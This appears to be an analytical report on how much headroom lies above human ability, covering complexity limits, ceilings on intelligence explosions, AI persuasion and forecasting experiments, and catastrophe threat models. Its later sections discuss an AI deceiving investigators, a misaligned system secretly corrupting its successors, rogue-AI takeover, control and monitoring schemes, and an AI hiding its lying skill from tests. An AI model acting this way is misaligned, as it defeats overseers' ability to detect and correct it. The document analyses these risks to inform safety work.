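In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a reader objects that its title and opening make different claims. A machine can fall far short of omniscience and still have plenty of headroom above people. The reader adds that a capable system would look for a plan that doesn't rely on predicting the unpredictable. A farmer who installs irrigation, for example, no longer has to know when it will rain. This answers the essay's challenge to headroom in general, but it doesn't create headroom at tasks that are themselves forecasts. For the weather on a date three months away, the best possible machine may be no better than a good almanac.

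### What hard problems do and don't rule out

An agent could know everything it needs to answer a question and still not know the answer. Wolpert gives the example of someone who multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells an agent the product. The product determines the primes, but the agent may have no feasible way to find them. A perfect agent would never have this problem, because it would see every consequence of what it knew.

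*Computational complexity theory* studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman wants the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns home. There are 181,440 possible tours of ten cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ of 20. Clever methods avoid checking every tour, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially for every known exact method. If each extra city doubles the work, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more cities, because ten doublings multiply the work by about a thousand.

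In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen rejects each step of the argument that great intelligence will bring small rewards. The argument assumes that important problems are hard in this sense, that better agents can therefore solve only slightly larger ones, and that solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.

The error in the first step is to treat the worst case as the usual one. People have found the shortest possible tours of as many as 85,900 cities, because real maps are much easier than the worst possible ones. An approximate answer is also often good enough. By 2007 someone had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. On a journey of 10,000 kilometres, that would add less than five kilometres.

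Some hardness results also rest on conjectures. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently produced candidate refutations of a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that certain logical puzzles need exponential time in the worst case. A candidate refutation may well contain a mistake, and even a correct one wouldn't show that P = NP, because the time needed to solve the puzzles could still grow faster than any fixed power of their size.

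A modest advantage can also decide a contest with many rounds. A player who wins 60% of independent rounds wins a best-of-five match about 68% of the time, and a best-of-101 match about 98% of the time. In Branwen's chess example from 2016, the program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game, so, ignoring draws, it would lose a five-game match about once in 500. Chess also undermines the claim that some problems are too hard for machines to master, because the general forms of chess and Go are, in theory, at least as hard as those problems.

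Finally, an agent can often swap a hard problem for an easier one. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow markers stuck to the floor. Branwen points out that the US National Security Agency, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, got round encryption by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and exploiting bugs, none of which required a breakthrough in mathematics.

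But approximation and substitution don't always work. A cryptographic key that is 99.9% correct won't decrypt a message, and a careful owner won't leave the key written down where someone could find it. If a cipher is sound and its users make no mistakes, a superhuman generalist may be no more able to read their messages than anyone else. Hardness can therefore protect a particular secret, but it doesn't limit intelligence in general. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, says that to defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us.

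A perfect agent is therefore impossible, however much hardware it has. But people can't compute Kolmogorov complexity, foresee the choices of an equal who is predicting them, or forecast the weather for a day next year, and they are far more capable than mice. Limits that people and machines share can't by themselves keep machines at the human level. The best human chess players were never close to the limit of what is possible, though the best forecasters may already be when predicting the weather three months ahead.

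## How much room lies above human performance, and how much a threat needs

A perfect agent is impossible, but machines could still be anywhere from slightly better than people to far beyond them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies what might happen as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. If each system builds a better one, and does so faster, the result could be an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid growth in ability. Ord expects any such growth to level off, and he lists six ceilings that might stop it. The last column of the table is this report's judgement, based on the evidence about physics, hardware and brains in earlier sections.

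| Ceiling | Why it exists | Could it keep machines at the human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner has to run experiments and can lose an unfair game | No, since people are far below it |
| Resources | The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it is slow | No |
| Hardware | The best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | Probably not |
| Algorithms | The best neural network may waste much of its computing power | Unknown |
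| Training data | Much of what people know is not in any record | Yes, for some skills |
| Earlier stalls | The first system in the series may have flaws that it can't fix | Yes |

An intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence itself. Ord points out that people who discuss such explosions sometimes assume that growth stops only at those limits, and then treat the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. Two explosions could also stop at different levels, if one ran out of data and the other ran out of better algorithms.

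His simplest model of levelling off is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*,

where *A* is ability, *k* is the growth rate when nothing holds growth back, and *K* is the ceiling. Suppose *k* is 100% a year and the human level is 1. With a ceiling of 100, a machine at the human level still grows at 99% a year, but with a ceiling of 2 it grows at only 50%. When the same machine was at a hundredth of the human level, its growth rate would have been 99.99% in one case and 99.5% in the other. No measure of AI progress is precise enough to tell those apart, so fast progress below the human level is poor evidence of how far above it the ceiling lies.

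A lack of feedback may be the most serious obstacle to a superhuman generalist. Much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists, and that even a system with unlimited computing power might not beat people at everything. Diplomacy is one such area, because nobody can quickly check whether a treaty will keep the peace for 30 years. But human diplomats learn without an automatic checker, so this limit applies to one way of training machines and not to every possible learner.

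### Headroom in games

Games are the easiest place to measure headroom, because someone wins. Noughts and crosses has none. Go turned out to have a great deal. In a passage quoted by Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the program AlphaGo Zero beat a predecessor that was already superhuman by 100 games to 0. If the older program had had a 3% chance in each game, it would have lost all 100 only about 5% of the time, so its real chance was probably lower. On the usual rating scale, a player with an expected score of *E* is

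400 × log₁₀[*E*/(1 − *E*)]

points ahead of the opponent. An expected score of 97% therefore means a lead of about 600 points, which is larger than the 476 points between Komodo and Magnus Carlsen in the earlier chess example. The best human Go players were at least that far below what was possible.

Vinding is less impressed by such results. He points out that AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself three games, beat earlier programs by a much smaller margin.

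| Game | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% | 100 |
| Go | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 70 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 90 | 2 | 8 | 91% | 402 |

He notes that AlphaZero drew most of its chess games, and that its opponent was a year-old version of Stockfish running on unsuitable hardware. But AlphaZero lost none of the games, and the draws make the result hard to interpret. A chess player can make small mistakes and still draw, so a stronger opponent often can't turn a better understanding of the game into a win.

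Draws compress the top of the chess rating scale. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Suppose a program plays 100 games against a perfect player, drawing 95 and losing five. The perfect player scores 52.5%, which puts it only 17 rating points above the program, even if it understands the game far better. The largest handicap that the stronger side can overcome would be a better measure of the gap. In chess, the stronger player can start without a knight, and in Go, the weaker player can place extra stones before the game begins.

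Ord points out that a chess rating is logarithmic, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The choice of scale also matters outside games, such as when measuring reliability. A system that gets 99% of steps right can improve by only one percentage point. But if a job takes 1,000 steps and one error ruins it, that system succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while a system that gets 99.99% of steps right succeeds about 90% of the time.

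### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have little room to outperform people at many important tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main human weakness is speed, which is decisive in chess but irrelevant to most real work. In many other areas, they think chance in the events themselves creates a high "irreducible error", and that people are already close to that limit.

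They name two such areas. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Because the condition about self-interest is important to them, they criticise earlier tests in which people lost nothing by changing their minds, or lost only a £20 bonus that went to charity, which people often give to anyway.

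### The persuasion experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The researchers were mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

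The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with the control group, and how many more points AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance. When the researchers estimated the effect of each human persuader separately, none of the 318 estimates was above the AI's average.

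The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and the number of *accurate* claims less well.

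So the machine's advantage over people in these experiments came from speed and volume, which goes against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed rarely matters. But the best debaters did as well as the machine when each had 50 words, and nobody has yet shown that a persuader can do better than them at that length.

In the fourth experiment, people received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for that charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

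Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, most of them ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

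*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in two experiments with 19,145 people, that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But an advertisement can't reply, so it is easier to beat than a debater.

None of these experiments tests the prediction exactly as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People lose nothing by agreeing with a policy, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is the kind of test Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed in advance. Testing whether AI can talk people into seriously harming themselves would be unethical, so the exact prediction may never get a fair test. But the experiments do undermine the reasoning behind it. If humans were already nearly as persuasive as possible, champions with weeks to prepare shouldn't lose by four or five points to a machine that simply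 writes more. The result may not extend to face-to-face conversations, or to persuasion by friends and doctors the listener already trusts.

### The forecasting contests

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a platform where people forecast public events, reported that people still forecast better than AI and projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. But on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded that AI was level with *superforecasters*, the small group of people with the best records.

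These results are weaker evidence than they sound. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "level" means the researchers could not statistically distinguish the two groups, and compares tournament results to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, a company that enters these contests, so he has no obvious motive to play them down. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also reports that experts still think the top superforecasters are better than AI at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

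A developer at Preseen reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. That is hard to do without beating the market's prices, but he is only one trader, and journalists noticed him because he won. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treats founders' reports of such profits as credible but allows that one founder, who claims to be beating the stock market, may have been lucky.

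Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would also lead us to expect AI to match the best people. If people are close to the irreducible error, AI should catch up with them and then stop, whereas if there is plenty of headroom, it should keep going. The two theories differ only about what happens after parity, so reaching parity doesn't falsify the forecasting prediction. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but the forecasting prediction is at most "soon-to-be falsified".

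Error that looks irreducible can also shrink when a forecaster learns more. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For events that happen 70% of the time, the best constant forecast is 70%, and its average error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who always says 60% averages 0.22, so a better constant forecast would reduce their error by only 0.01. But suppose careful reading could separate these events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance of happening and one with a 45% chance. A forecaster who did that reading would have an average error of (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55)/2, or about 0.15.

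Machines can read a great deal. Telling the Future describes Preseen's system working through Ethiopian election results in Amharic and watching Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. It estimates that a model can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. The gap between human forecasters also suggests that ordinary ones are far from the limit. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. There is probably some room above superforecasters too, though less for events that chaos makes unpredictable.

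### When a test runs out

Benchmarks also impose a ceiling, because nobody can score more than 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to reaching the summit of a mountain and finding a higher peak behind it. Ord has a similar worry about the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work, so even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at tasks of that kind. Another system might solve much harder ones.

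Open problems are a better check on guesses about ceilings because they have no built-in top score. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes how its author doubted in 2025 that language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing new insights near the frontier of knowledge. He changed his mind once they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several recent examples, including a proposed proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be. The proposed proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

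Such a proof is good evidence that mathematicians had not reached the ceiling. Some problems stay open because few people have worked on them, so the proof doesn't measure how far the ceiling is above human ability. Even after a computer checks the proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant.

### What better thinking cannot speed up

A machine could think far better than any person and still get little done, because thinking is only one part of most work. Experiments take time, data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, institutions change slowly, and the laws of physics can't be changed.

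Slow experiments are the clearest case. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because each round of learning had to be safe enough for public roads. If developing a drug takes two years of thought and eight years of trials, infinitely fast thought only cuts the total from ten years to eight. But better thought can also improve the choice of experiments. If nine out of ten candidate drugs fail their trials, a laboratory needs ten trials on average for each success, but it would need only two if better judgement raised the success rate to one in two.

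Missing data is harder to get around. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and a company may refuse to share the rest, so even a more intelligent newcomer still has to ask for information.

Institutions can delay a technology's effects even when the technology works. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electric power brought factories little gain for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

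Vinding observes that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster. He estimates that most machines and power sources already work at 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows. An engine at 25% of that maximum can double its efficiency only twice, whoever designs it. This is one reason he is sceptical that AI will cause runaway growth. The argument is persuasive for engines, but less so for software or medicine, where we know of no limit that close.

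Several of these limits delay benefits more than they protect people. Slow institutions mostly limit defenders. A hospital needs approval, training and new procedures before it can use an AI system, but a criminal who uses one to send fraudulent messages needs none of these. Slow experiments also limit attackers, because anyone who attacks through the physical world has to find materials and test their plan.

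### What a catastrophe requires

Some threats depend on an agent with no weaknesses, and others don't.

| Threat | What it requires | If no maximal agent is possible |
|---|---|---|
| An AI defeats every possible defence from any starting point | Perfect foresight and no weak skill | The threat disappears |
| One AI overtakes all its rivals | A large lead, hardware and energy | It becomes less likely, and people have more time to notice |
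| An AI gains a decisive advantage in one field | Superiority in that field and slow defenders | Little changes |
| Huge numbers of expert-level copies act together | Computing power | Little changes |
| People use AI to do harm | Expert help on demand | Nothing changes |
| People gradually hand over control | Systems that are useful and seem trustworthy | Nothing changes |

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that an advantage in a few fields is enough to make an AI dangerous, once the list of problems that are trivial for it and insurmountable for us is even moderately long. Humans, for example, are far less hardy than tardigrades, but can clear them from a square kilometre if they want to.

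Weak skills matter when a plan can't avoid them. Suppose an AI's plan has five steps and it has a 90% chance of success at each. The plan has a 59% chance of working. If one step is deceiving an investigator, and the AI has only a 20% chance of managing that, the plan's chance falls to 13%. With 20 independent attempts, the AI would still have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the first failure leads people to shut it down, it gets only one attempt. A bounded agent is therefore much less dangerous when people can detect a failed attempt and respond to it, but hardly less dangerous otherwise.

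Running many copies of an AI can make up for some of the missing skill. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed job falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. A million copies of a persuader as good as the one in the Oxford experiments could hold about 100 million 14-minute conversations a day. But they would need 100 million willing listeners, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that access and attention may limit persuasion more than skill does. Identical copies also have the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one may stop all of them.

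The threat from a single AI that overtakes everyone depends heavily on how high Ord's ceilings are. If progress stalls early, rivals catch up. But a lead doesn't require a perfect mind. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead over a rival would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Ord adds that a single system with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. It would need to be in the right place and escape notice, which is a much lower standard than being best at everything.

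### Defenders who also use AI

A reader of *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* thinks other AIs would keep a dangerous one in check. Systems that cooperate can copy one another's good ideas and share experiments, so they should pull ahead of any that work alone. A rogue AI that tried to take over would face a larger and more capable alliance with its own reasons to stop it.

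The essay's author replied that such an alliance might not last, because each member would gain by cheating when it could get away with it. The reader asked for a proof, and pointed out that groups which punish cheats can outcompete groups which don't. Neither of them has shown whether the alliance would last. The author's other objection seems stronger. If developers build all the systems in similar ways, the systems' aims may be wrong in the same way, and then the alliance could be stable and still harm people.

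Defence is also harder in some fields than in others. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. An attacker can use the same ability to break in. Defenders have the advantage if they search first and install the repairs quickly, but many organisations take months to install them. The delay is worse in biology because a new vaccine has to go through trials. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk, and one malicious person with expert help would be enough to create it.

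Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on control, giving each system access only to what it needs, monitoring what it does, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They think this is manageable if AI isn't much more capable than people with AI help, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that control is enough without alignment.

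The persuasion experiments make the human guards in such a scheme look less reliable, though shifting someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points is very different from getting a guard to open a door. They also suggest that if an AI's advantage comes from writing a lot very quickly, its supervisors can take the simple precaution of limiting how much and how fast it writes to them and checking its claims before they reply.

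Any such precaution depends on a weakness that the next version may not have. If supervisors rely on an AI being a poor liar, they have to test how well each new version lies before giving it the same access as the last one. The test also has to work on a system that may have a reason to hide that skill.
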